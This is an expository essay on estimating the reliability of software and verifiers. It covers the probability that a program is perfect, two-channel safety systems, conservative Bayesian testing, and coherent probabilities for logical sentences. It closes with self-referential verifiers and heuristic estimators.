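Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. This differs from correctness, which is relative to a written specification, because software can meet a mistaken specification and still be imperfect. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to requirements that were mistaken about how to judge a computer's health.

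Let q be the probability that a program is imperfect. A perfect program never fails, so the probability of failure on a random demand is q multiplied by the probability that the program fails if it is imperfect. An assessor who knows nothing about the second probability can set it to 1 and conclude that the failure probability is at most q.

She can often do better. Rushby notes that assessors of nuclear protection systems have traditionally relied on random testing to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which in effect sets q to 1. If verification justified a q of one in ten, the tests would have to show only 10⁻³, which takes about a tenth as many tests. For the 20-bit program, the partial proof shows that at most 1/16 of inputs fail, even if the program is imperfect. If the engineer puts q at 20%, her probability that a random input fails is at most 0.2 × 1/16, or 1.25%.

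A partial proof can also change q, by an amount that depends on where the engineer expects faults to be. Suppose she starts with even odds between a perfect program and one with exactly one failing input. If she thinks that input is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576, the proof rules out 15/16 of the possibilities, and her belief in perfection rises from 50% to about 94%. But if she thinks there is a 90% chance that a failing input would begin with four 1s, because that is where the complicated code is, the same proof raises her belief only to about 53%. The second assumption may be more realistic, since code that a verifier can't prove correct is often code that people find difficult too.

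### Two channels are safer than one

Littlewood and Rushby's main result concerns systems with a backup. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might believe its design is perfect.

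The complex system, channel A, fails on a random demand with probability p, and the simple one, channel B, is imperfect with probability q.

1. If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor also shuts down. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
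3. By the ordinary rule for joint events, this equals q multiplied by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect.
4. If p is already known, learning that B is imperfect gives no further information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability that A fails is therefore still p.

So the system fails with probability at most p × q. If p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁶. To show this bound by testing the whole system, engineers would need about three million demands without a failure.

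The fourth step relies on the independence assumption, which would be wrong for two ordinary channels. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, we cannot conclude that both fail on one in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a failure of the first channel suggests a hard demand, on which the second is also more likely to fail. Experiments have confirmed that independently written programs do not fail independently. Channel B's imperfection avoids this difficulty because it doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

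However, nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor's uncertainty about one may be linked to her uncertainty about the other. If A fails during testing, she may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the system was for, and that would make her doubt B as well.

The effect can be large. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the developers of both channels worked from the same mistaken requirements. In that case, A fails on 1% of demands and B is certainly imperfect. Otherwise, both channels are flawless. Her average values for p and q are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². But there is a 1% chance that the system may fail on 1% of demands, so the bound is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, the same as for A alone.

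Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C that some shared fault makes both channels fail. The bound becomes roughly C + p × q. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, a limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared faults. With the values of p and q above, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and more than 90% of it comes from C, so making channel B more trustworthy would hardly lower it.

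A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo does not need the two beliefs to be independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This follows from the union bound, since the chance that at least one belief is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%. The result doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be if either belief is wrong, so it doesn't yield an overall probability of failure.

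### Testing the 65,536 open cases

Suppose the engineer with the 20-bit program picks 3,000 different inputs at random from the 65,536 that the verifier could not resolve, and the program handles all of them correctly. As with the 2,995 random tests described earlier, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the unresolved inputs fail. If all inputs to the program are equally likely, combining this result with the proof lowers the bound on the overall failure probability to 0.1% × 1/16, or about 0.006%. Without the proof, she would have needed about 48,000 random tests of the whole program to reach the same bound.

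This is good evidence that failures are rare, but very weak evidence that there are none. If exactly one unresolved input fails, the chance that 3,000 tests miss it is 1 − 3,000/65,536, or 95.4%, so the results would nearly always be the same as if no input failed.

Bayes' theorem turns this into a change in belief. Suppose that before the tests the engineer gives even odds to two possibilities, that no unresolved input fails and that exactly one does. Her belief in a perfect program after the tests is

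0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.954) = 51.2%.

Three thousand successful tests have raised it by 1.2 percentage points. To reach 90%, she would have to test about 58,000 of the 65,536 inputs.

The tests are more informative if she expected a faulty program to fail on many inputs. The table shows the result when she starts with even odds between a perfect program and one with a given number of failing inputs.

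| Failing inputs if the program is faulty | Chance that all 3,000 tests pass anyway | Belief in perfection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 51.2% |
| 10 | about 63% | about 62% |
| 100 | about 0.9% | about 99% |

A typical programming mistake might well affect hundreds of inputs, so the engineer might reasonably use the last row. But she would need a reason beyond the test results to exclude the first row.

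A single failing input matters for the two-channel argument because the argument needs B to be perfect. Even a rare fault in B might coincide with a failure of A. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since extended the argument to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The table shows how much a conclusion can depend on the prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor has evidence for that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend. The method then gives the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would lead to after the tests.

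The 51.2% is an answer of this kind. Suppose the engineer's only prior belief is a 50% chance that no unresolved input fails. She ends up least confident if she assigns the other 50% to exactly one input failing, because a fault that affects only one input is the hardest to detect.

The worst case changes with the claim. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that some software is perfect and has no other prior beliefs. She sees it handle 3,000 random demands correctly and wants to know how likely it is to handle the next 3,000. A fault that occurs once in a billion demands would now hardly matter, and one that occurs once in ten would have shown up already. The worst fault lies in between, at about one failure in 3,400 demands. Software with that fault has a 41% chance of passing each set of 3,000, so the assessor's probability that the next set goes well is

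(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41²) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41), or about 83%.

Any prior that gives perfection a 50% chance yields at least this figure. If she starts out 90% sure of perfection, the minimum is about 97%. If she has no belief in perfection and makes no other assumption in its place, the worst case is zero, however many tests the software has passed. A verification result can therefore be very valuable to someone who also relies on testing.

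Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for beliefs about several ranges of failure probability, and show how much more testing such caution requires. To conclude that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands, an assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she specifies only how much of that prior lies below one in a million and below one in ten thousand, she needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

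*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In the paper's hypothetical case, an assessor has become 95% confident in the monitor after a very long run without failures, and then it fails once. The problem is to work out how much more successful operation would restore her confidence.

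If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, the analysis requires a finite number of successes. If the log does record it, and the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind, she may need about a thousand times more. If she can't justify those minimums, no number of successes is enough, because a good monitor might almost never fail in the way this one did, which would make the one failure strong evidence that this monitor is bad. So an assessor with a vague log can reach an optimistic conclusion even though the method is called conservative. The method protects her against a badly chosen prior, but not against missing evidence or a wrong statistical model.

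A common modelling mistake is to treat tests as independent when they are not. An unreliable car that spends weeks on quiet roads can go a long time without a failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor state how much she doubts independence, and apply the result to nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They find that if she doesn't start with enough confidence, further success will eventually make her less confident that the system is reliable enough, because a very long run without failures can begin to suggest that the tests were all alike.

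### How a verified program can still be imperfect

Verification doesn't reduce q to zero, because a proof can be flawed or about the wrong thing. Rushby's 2009 paper describes the ways this can happen.

The developers may have misunderstood what the system needs to do. Rushby regards this as the main source of failures in safety-critical systems, and in 2013 he traced all aircraft incidents due to software to flawed requirements rather than mistakes in the code. He still leaves this risk out of his estimate of q, arguing that a simple backup or monitor takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, so a mistake there would undermine much more than the software. That may be fair for a reactor's shutdown system, but for most other software it leaves out the largest risk.

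Even when the requirements are right, their formal version may be wrong. If a specification contradicts itself, a verifier can prove anything from it. Engineers can rule this out by constructing a mathematical example that satisfies the specification. It is harder to detect a specification that is consistent but doesn't mean what its writers intended. From his own experience, Rushby considers this the greatest danger in formal verification. When researchers ran automated checks on several specifications written without such tools, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby advises engineers to challenge a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it, and by checking that statements that should be false have counterexamples.

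Assumptions about the environment can be wrong in the same way, and the analysis may have left out parts of the system. Engineers may verify an algorithm and then translate it into C by hand, or assume exact square roots where the machine rounds them. Rushby recommends testing even verified software, because tests on the real machine can expose a false assumption.

Finally, the verifier may have a bug. Rushby worries least about this risk, although it tends to be outsiders' main concern. He acknowledges that all the major verification systems have had flaws, but as of 2009 he knew of no false theorem that anyone had relied on. Developers can reduce the risk further by having a small, separate program check each proof. The core of one theorem prover, HOL Light, is about 400 lines long, and researchers have used a stronger version of the prover to prove that core sound.

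For a backup channel that needs a q of about 10⁻⁴, Rushby considers it plausible to assign a probability of 10⁻⁴ to a wrong formal specification, a similar figure to gaps in the analysis, and 10⁻⁵ to a faulty tool. These add up to about twice the target, though he means them only as orders of magnitude.

### Where does q come from?

Rushby himself raises the objection that nobody has measured any of these numbers. In *What Is Assurance?*, his slides on the same work, he calls his figures feasible and plausible, then asks, "Really? Why 10⁻³ and not 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴?" Littlewood and Rushby also admit that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose in practice.

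Their reply relies partly on the record of aircraft software. In 2013, Rushby wrote that no aircraft had crashed because of software, and that there had been enough flying to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour or even 10⁻⁸. A long record without failures is also stronger evidence that software is perfect than that it is imperfect but extremely reliable. So the process behind that software may have produced very small values of q.

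But Rushby also reads the same record a second way. There had been several incidents, so the true rate might be only about 10⁻⁷. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, and perhaps this testing accounts for a factor of 10⁻³ and the work on correctness for only 10⁻⁴. He says he doesn't know which reading is right. The record has since become worse, because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, acting on faulty sensor readings, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof against that specification would not have prevented the crashes.

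A more modest reply is that assessors do not need an exact value for q. Rushby points out in *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?* (V&V is verification and validation) that the conventional approach already sets q to 1, and that any lower value would improve the estimate. An assessor who can defend a q of at most one in ten has gained something, even if she can't defend one in ten thousand. This argument is convincing for the nuclear example, where a factor of ten saves a great deal of testing, but it doesn't support the very small values that aircraft would need.

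Experience with earlier products might help to justify a value for q. Littlewood and Rushby interpret q as the share of imperfect programs among all those that a comparable team might have written for the same task, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, use the operating record of similar systems to support cautious claims. By the same rule of thumb as for tests, an assessor would need about 300 comparable programs, all of them perfect, to claim with 95% confidence that q is below 1%. She would also have to know that they were perfect, but she can observe only that they haven't failed yet.

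## The view that a verifier needs consistent probabilities for all logical sentences

Littlewood and Rushby's q is a single number for a whole program, but a verifier usually breaks a property into lemmas, intermediate statements that together imply the property. It may prove some lemmas and leave others open. If it gave each open lemma a probability, it would need rules for combining these numbers into a probability for the property.

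The main requirement of this view is coherence. Logicians have studied coherent probabilities for the sentences of formal languages since the 1950s. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) traces the approach to papers by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964.

### Three lemmas and one property

The property of the 20-bit program, that no input triggers an error, splits into three lemmas:

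- No input with a 0 among its first four bits fails. The verifier has proved this.
- Lemma A: no input that begins with 11110 fails.
- Lemma B: no input that begins with 11111 fails.

A and B each cover 32,768 of the unresolved inputs. Suppose the verifier gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8. The property holds exactly when A and B both hold, so we need the probability of "A and B".

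By the laws of probability, P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B), which is 1.7 here. Since P(A or B) can't exceed 1, P(A and B) is at least 0.7. It also can't exceed 0.8, because "A and B" implies B. Coherence therefore puts the property between 0.7 and 0.8, and the exact value depends on how A and B are related:

| Relation between A and B | Both hold | Only A holds | Only B holds | Neither holds |
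|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one of them is false | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| B implies A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

A verifier that multiplied 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72 would be assuming independence. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for single inputs, and if one mistake could affect both groups, the correct answer would be above 0.72.

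The upper limit of 0.8 also holds only if the property is equivalent to the lemmas. Verifiers often use lemmas that are stronger than necessary, so the property could hold even if a lemma is false. With such lemmas, only the lower limit of 0.7 remains.

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose the verifier gives A 0.9, B 0.8 and the property 0.65, and its owner will buy or sell tickets at those prices. Each ticket pays £1 if its statement is true. A gambler sells the owner tickets on A and B for £1.70 and buys a ticket on the property for 65p, which leaves the gambler with £1.05. If A and B both hold, the gambler pays out £2 and collects £1. If only one holds, the gambler pays out £1 and collects nothing. The gambler makes 5p in both cases, and £1.05 if neither holds. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty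 and Logical Induction*, credits this argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

### The coherence conditions

To state the requirement in general, we choose a theory T, which is a set of axioms strong enough to describe computations. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. An assignment P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent if it meets two conditions:

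1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar rules follow. T proves that exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" are never both true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Since the probability of "not ψ" is 1 − P(ψ), P(φ) is at most P(ψ).

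These conditions amount to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Gaifman. We can see why by listing all the sentences of the language and drawing a tree. The first fork has one branch where the first sentence is true and one where it is false. Each branch forks again on the second sentence, and so on. We start with a probability of 1 at the root and divide it at every fork. Coherence ensures that the two parts add up to the whole and that any branch that contradicts T gets probability 0. A path that continues forever without a contradiction decides every sentence, so it is a complete, consistent theory. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the paths on which it is true. Each row of the table above is such a tree, cut off after the two sentences A and B.

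There is more than one such path because T leaves some sentences undecided. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory of this kind does. If T decided every sentence, there would be only one path and every probability would be 0 or 1.

### What the constructions guarantee about universal statements

Many different probability assignments are coherent, so logicians have looked for ones with other desirable features. For verification, the most important sentences are universal statements such as "no input triggers an error". If a program accepts any whole number as input, nobody can check such a statement by running every case.

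A coherent assignment can give probability 1 to "input 0 is safe", "input 1 is safe" and so on for every number, and still give probability 0 to "every input is safe". This is possible because T usually has unintended models, which contain extra objects that come after all the ordinary numbers, and the failure could occur at one of those objects. Gaifman's condition rules this out by requiring the probability of a universal statement to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all hold.

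Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, add a second condition, named after Antoine Cournot. A sentence must get a probability above zero if it is true in at least one model where every false universal statement has a counterexample with a name in the language. To show that both conditions can be met together, they list all the sentences that have such a model. For the i-th sentence, they pick one such model and give it a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is then the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

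Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment meets both conditions exactly when evidence can confirm every universal statement that has such a model. Suppose we observe a device whose code we don't have, and give a probability of 0.3 to "it never fails". After n successful runs, our confidence should be 0.3 divided by the probability we originally gave to n successes in a row:

| Original probability of n successes in a row | Confidence that the device never fails, after seeing them |
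|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.31 | about 97% |

Gaifman's condition makes the number on the left fall towards 0.3, so confidence rises towards 100%. If the number levelled off at 0.5, confidence would never pass 60%. If "it never fails" had a starting probability of zero, no number of successes could raise it, just as an assessor who gives perfection zero probability can't come to believe in it from testing alone.

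A verifier does have the code, so if every run of the program finishes, T can prove what happens on each input. When no input fails, T proves for every n that the first n cases are safe, so each of those statements has probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, "no input fails" then has probability 1 too, even if T can't prove it. When some input fails, the probability is 0. The assignment is therefore correct about every property of this kind, which no program could achieve. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate the prior that Hutter and colleagues defined.

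Demski had proposed a different construction in 2012, which a program can approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a variant that builds a complete theory at random:

1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Generate a random computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, and read its output as a list of sentences.
3. If those sentences are consistent with everything accepted so far, accept them all. Otherwise discard the program.
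4. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. Simple sentences have an advantage because coin tosses produce short programs more often than long ones. If a 30-bit program prints only one sentence, and that sentence is consistent with T, then the sentence's probability is at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

This construction doesn't satisfy Gaifman's condition. Suppose a program never fails but T can't prove it. The sentence "some input fails" is then consistent with T, so the random process sometimes accepts it, and the probability of "no input fails" stays below 1. Running the program on more inputs doesn't raise that probability, since T already proves that each of those runs is safe. We can therefore have an assignment that is right about all such universal statements or one that a program can approximate, but not both.

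### Why no program can compute the ideal

A fully coherent reasoner must assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the property of the 20-bit program and to each of lemmas A and B. The numbers 0.9 and 0.8 are consistent with the relations between the two lemmas and the property, but not with those between the lemmas and arithmetic.

A verifier can't remove this incoherence by computing for longer, because no program can compute a coherent assignment for all sentences. Such a program would separate the provable sentences, which all get 1, from the refutable ones, which all get 0. To see why this is impossible, suppose a program S always finishes, answers "yes" to every sentence that T proves, and answers "no" to every sentence that T refutes. On undecided sentences, S may give either answer. We can write another program, D, that does the following:

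1. It constructs the sentence "D outputs no", using a copy of its own code.
2. It runs S on that sentence.
3. It outputs whatever S answers.

If S answers "yes", then D outputs "yes". T can check this by following the computation, so T refutes the sentence "D outputs no", and S should have answered "no". If S answers "no", then D outputs "no". T proves the sentence, so S should have answered "yes". So S can't exist.

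Accepting some error doesn't solve the problem. If a program could compute coherent probabilities to within 0.4, it would give every provable sentence at least 0.6 and every refutable one at most 0.4, so it would still separate them. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a distribution over the sentences of a sufficiently rich theory must be either uncomputable or inconsistent. A working verifier has to compute its probabilities, so they will be inconsistent somewhere.

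### Weaker requirements

In 2004, Gaifman proposed a version for reasoners with limited resources, whose probabilities must be coherent only over a limited collection of sentences and only under the logical relations they can take into account. By this standard, a verifier may assign 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72 to A, B and the property as long as it has found no further connection between them.

If it does find one, it has to revise its probabilities. Suppose it proves that B implies A. The case in which only B holds, which had probability 0.08, is then impossible. If the verifier discards that case and scales up the rest, the property's probability rises from 0.72 to 0.72/0.92, or about 0.78. A's rises to about 0.98 and B's falls to about 0.78. Soares and Fallenstein's approximation to coherence works in the same way. This approach lets a verifier update its probabilities when it proves something,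 but it doesn't specify how to choose the initial values of 0.9 and 0.8.

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the main technical difficulty was to relax logical consistency for a reasoner with limited resources without losing useful inferences. Soares and Fallenstein considered neither Christiano's prior nor Demski's fully satisfactory, and wrote that researchers had not yet settled which features such a prior should have, or even which it could have.

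Garrabrant and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that an algorithm's probabilities can become coherent eventually and still be useless in the meantime. For example, the algorithm could print 0.99 for every property until it finds a proof or a counterexample. They therefore propose inductive coherence, which also requires the algorithm to use patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If some fast program can list one theorem after another, the probability that the algorithm assigns to the n-th theorem at its n-th stage must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs become longer much faster than the algorithm could find them.

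They give an algorithm that meets this requirement, but at stage n it has to consider 2ⁿ random programs, which is over a billion billion at stage 60. The theorem also sets no limit on how many stages it takes for a pattern to have an effect.

Inductive coherence also doesn't ensure that an algorithm learns frequencies. If a kind of computation returns an error one time in ten, and nobody has a fast way to tell which runs will fail, a sensible estimate for the next case is 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to reach that estimate. The algorithm in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) can learn such frequencies, but it may never settle on a probability for a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable. A year later came logical inductors, which set the probabilities of sentences like prices in a betting market.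 They can learn the frequencies and also settle on probabilities for such sentences.

Another approach bases probabilities on what an incomplete prover has ruled out. *On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) assigns probabilities to "possibilities", a concept from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A possibility describes which kinds of object exist and how they relate to each other, up to a chosen level of detail. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the possibilities in which it holds. Some possibilities contain hidden contradictions, and no program can find all of these, so a contradictory possibility keeps some probability until the prover refutes it. Two equivalent statements can therefore have different probabilities until someone proves that they are equivalent.

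Suppose the prover starts with ten equally likely possibilities and the property holds in six of them. If it refutes two of the four in which the property fails, the property's probability rises from 60% to 75%. This is close to what the engineer with an UNKNOWN verdict wants, since an unfinished proof attempt has produced a probability. A later paper, *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020), combines a resource-limited prover, which can rule possibilities out, with an incomplete model checker, which can confirm others by finding an example.

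There are far too many possibilities to list. A simple example is a language whose only relation is "less than", with descriptions that mention at most two objects at a time. An object may or may not be less than itself, which gives 2 options. A second object can relate to the first and to itself in 8 ways, and each of those 8 may or may not occur, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds of object. Each kind may or may not exist, which gives 2⁵¹² possibilities, a number with 155 digits. For this reason, Huang describes the 2019 paper as a thought experiment. The method also still needs a defensible prior, because the 75% came from assuming that all ten possibilities were equally likely.

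### Does every sentence have a sensible probability?

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, doubts that it makes sense to give every sentence a probability. Kosoy accepts that some mathematical claims clearly have one, such as the claim that the number 7,614,829 on a licence plate is prime. Among numbers of that size, about 6% are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to a little over 20%. Someone can bet on that figure and settle the bet with a short calculation. (The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099.)

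It is less clear what it would mean to bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers", the open conjecture that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. If the conjecture is true, checking numbers one by one will never confirm it. A proof might settle the bet, but only for people who are certain that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows whether a proof exists. The usual axioms also neither prove nor refute some sentences, so they could never settle a bet on those.

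Kosoy instead considers a class of problems and a rule for drawing problems from it at random. The best estimator is the fast program whose probabilities have the smallest average squared error, up to a negligible difference. Under some technical conditions, such an estimator is calibrated on the class.

This objection is much stronger for programs with unlimited inputs or memory than for properties like that of the 20-bit program, where a finite computation would settle the bet. It also suggests that a verifier doesn't need to assign coherent probabilities to all sentences. The engineer needs consistent probabilities for perhaps a few hundred lemmas about her program, but not for unrelated sentences such as the claim that an odd perfect number exists.

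### Sentences about the verifier's own probabilities

A verifier is itself a program, so some sentences about programs are about the verifier. This leads to a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). We can use Gödel's methods to construct a sentence G equivalent to "the verifier gives G a probability below 1/2".

Suppose the verifier gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities and 0 to every false one. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the verifier gives it a probability below 1/2. If the verifier gives G a probability below 1/2, then G is true and should have probability 1. Otherwise, G is false and should have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent verifier can be exactly right about all of its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved a similar result in 1936, that a sufficiently expressive language can't define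 truth for its own sentences.

Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way around this in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They asked for slightly less than exact self-knowledge. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

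P(G) must be exactly 1/2. If it were below 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) is below 1/2". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would give probability 1 to "P(G) is above 1/2", so P(G) would be 0, also a contradiction. The value 1/2 avoids both contradictions because the principle only covers values strictly between a and b. P gives probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

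Christiano and colleagues proved that a coherent assignment with this feature exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof doesn't provide a verifier, however, because it gives no way to compute the assignment.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It gives some sentences only bounds on their probability, which may be as wide as 0 to 1 inclusive. For a verifier, this would be much like returning UNKNOWN for sentences such as G.

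### Accepting a system as strong as itself

Self-reference also causes trouble when a verifier has to approve a new version of itself. Suppose the old and new verifiers both prove properties from the axioms of T. Before switching to the new verifier, we would like the old one to prove that everything the new one proves is true.

If T is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true. Such a guarantee would include the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can do that. The problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after a more general result by Martin Löb. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky summarises it roughly as the problem that mathematical systems can prove the soundness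 only of weaker systems.

One solution is to start with a stronger theory than necessary, as in the proof that the core of HOL Light is sound. *Consolidated public reviews*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned on MIRI's work, describes a system that can approve a limited number of successors in turn. For n rounds of approval, the system assumes that n nested "inaccessible cardinals" exist, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist. Each round uses up one, so the designers have to decide in advance how many rounds to allow.

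Replacing proof with probability doesn't automatically remove the obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein note that many of Gödel's limits carry over to early probabilistic logics. The sentence G gives a simple example. A natural way for a verifier to endorse its own judgement would be to treat any sentence as at least 50% likely, given that its probability for that sentence is at least 1/2. But if the verifier's probability for G is at least 1/2, then G is false, so the probability of G given that condition is 0.

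A verifier can still give a high probability to T's consistency, even though Gödel's theorem prevents T from proving it. If every theorem of T is true, T neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so a coherent assignment can give that consistency a probability of 0.99.

This justifies a useful degree of confidence in the new verifier. Suppose T proves a property of the form "no input fails" for a program whose runs all finish. If the property were false, some input would fail, and T could also prove that by following the run, so T would be inconsistent. The property is therefore true if T is consistent. This argument can be carried out in T itself, so before any of the proofs are available, the old verifier can assign a probability of at least 99% to the claim that every property of this kind that the new verifier proves from T will hold. The doubt does not grow with each upgrade, as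 long as every version uses the same axioms and has no bugs, because the 1% is always the probability that T is inconsistent.

An assignment that gave the consistency of T a probability of only 1% would also meet the coherence conditions, so the 99% has to be based on something besides those conditions, such as the long record of mathematicians using these axioms without finding a contradiction.

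## Heuristic estimators: best guesses from incomplete arguments

Coherence limits how a verifier's probabilities can relate to each other, but it doesn't supply the starting probabilities. The 0.9 and 0.8 for lemmas A and B had no basis in the program's code. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to derive such probabilities from the code, using arguments that work like proofs but fill some of the gaps with default assumptions.

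*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the ordinary proof verifier, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "?". It returns the same "?" for a proof with one missing step as for a page of nonsense. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a probability. With no arguments it returns a default probability, and each new argument may change the estimate.

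The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument has to be conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to combine them into one best guess. A proof verifier does not need to combine arguments, since one valid proof is enough.

More generally, an estimator can guess the value of any precisely defined number Y. We can write its guess as G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ), where π₁ to πₘ are the arguments. To get the probability of a statement, we let Y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator must run quickly, and someone else has to supply the arguments, just as someone has to supply a proof to a proof checker.

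### Twenty digits of square roots

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with a sum that anyone can check. Take the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120, and add up the sixth digit after the decimal point of each. Before doing any calculation, we have no reason to favour one digit over another, so a sensible guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. Each argument is a calculation of one digit:

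| Digits calculated so far | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 (the digit is 5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (5, 4) | 9 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 to √104 (5, 4, 1, 9) | 19 + 16 × 4.5 = 91 |
| All twenty | 78 |

An argument can also give partial information. For example, a calculation might show only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth decimal digit of √101 must then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the best guess for that digit rises from 4.5 to 6.5.

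The true sum is 78, so the first calculation made the estimate slightly worse. This can happen with any estimator, because correct information may by chance move the estimate away from the true value. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every argument to improve the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

The main default assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. In symbols, the estimator starts from

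E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E stands for the average or expected value. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially the same form in 2012. They argue that if we have to guess, and know nothing about how X and Y are related, we have no reason to guess too high or too low.

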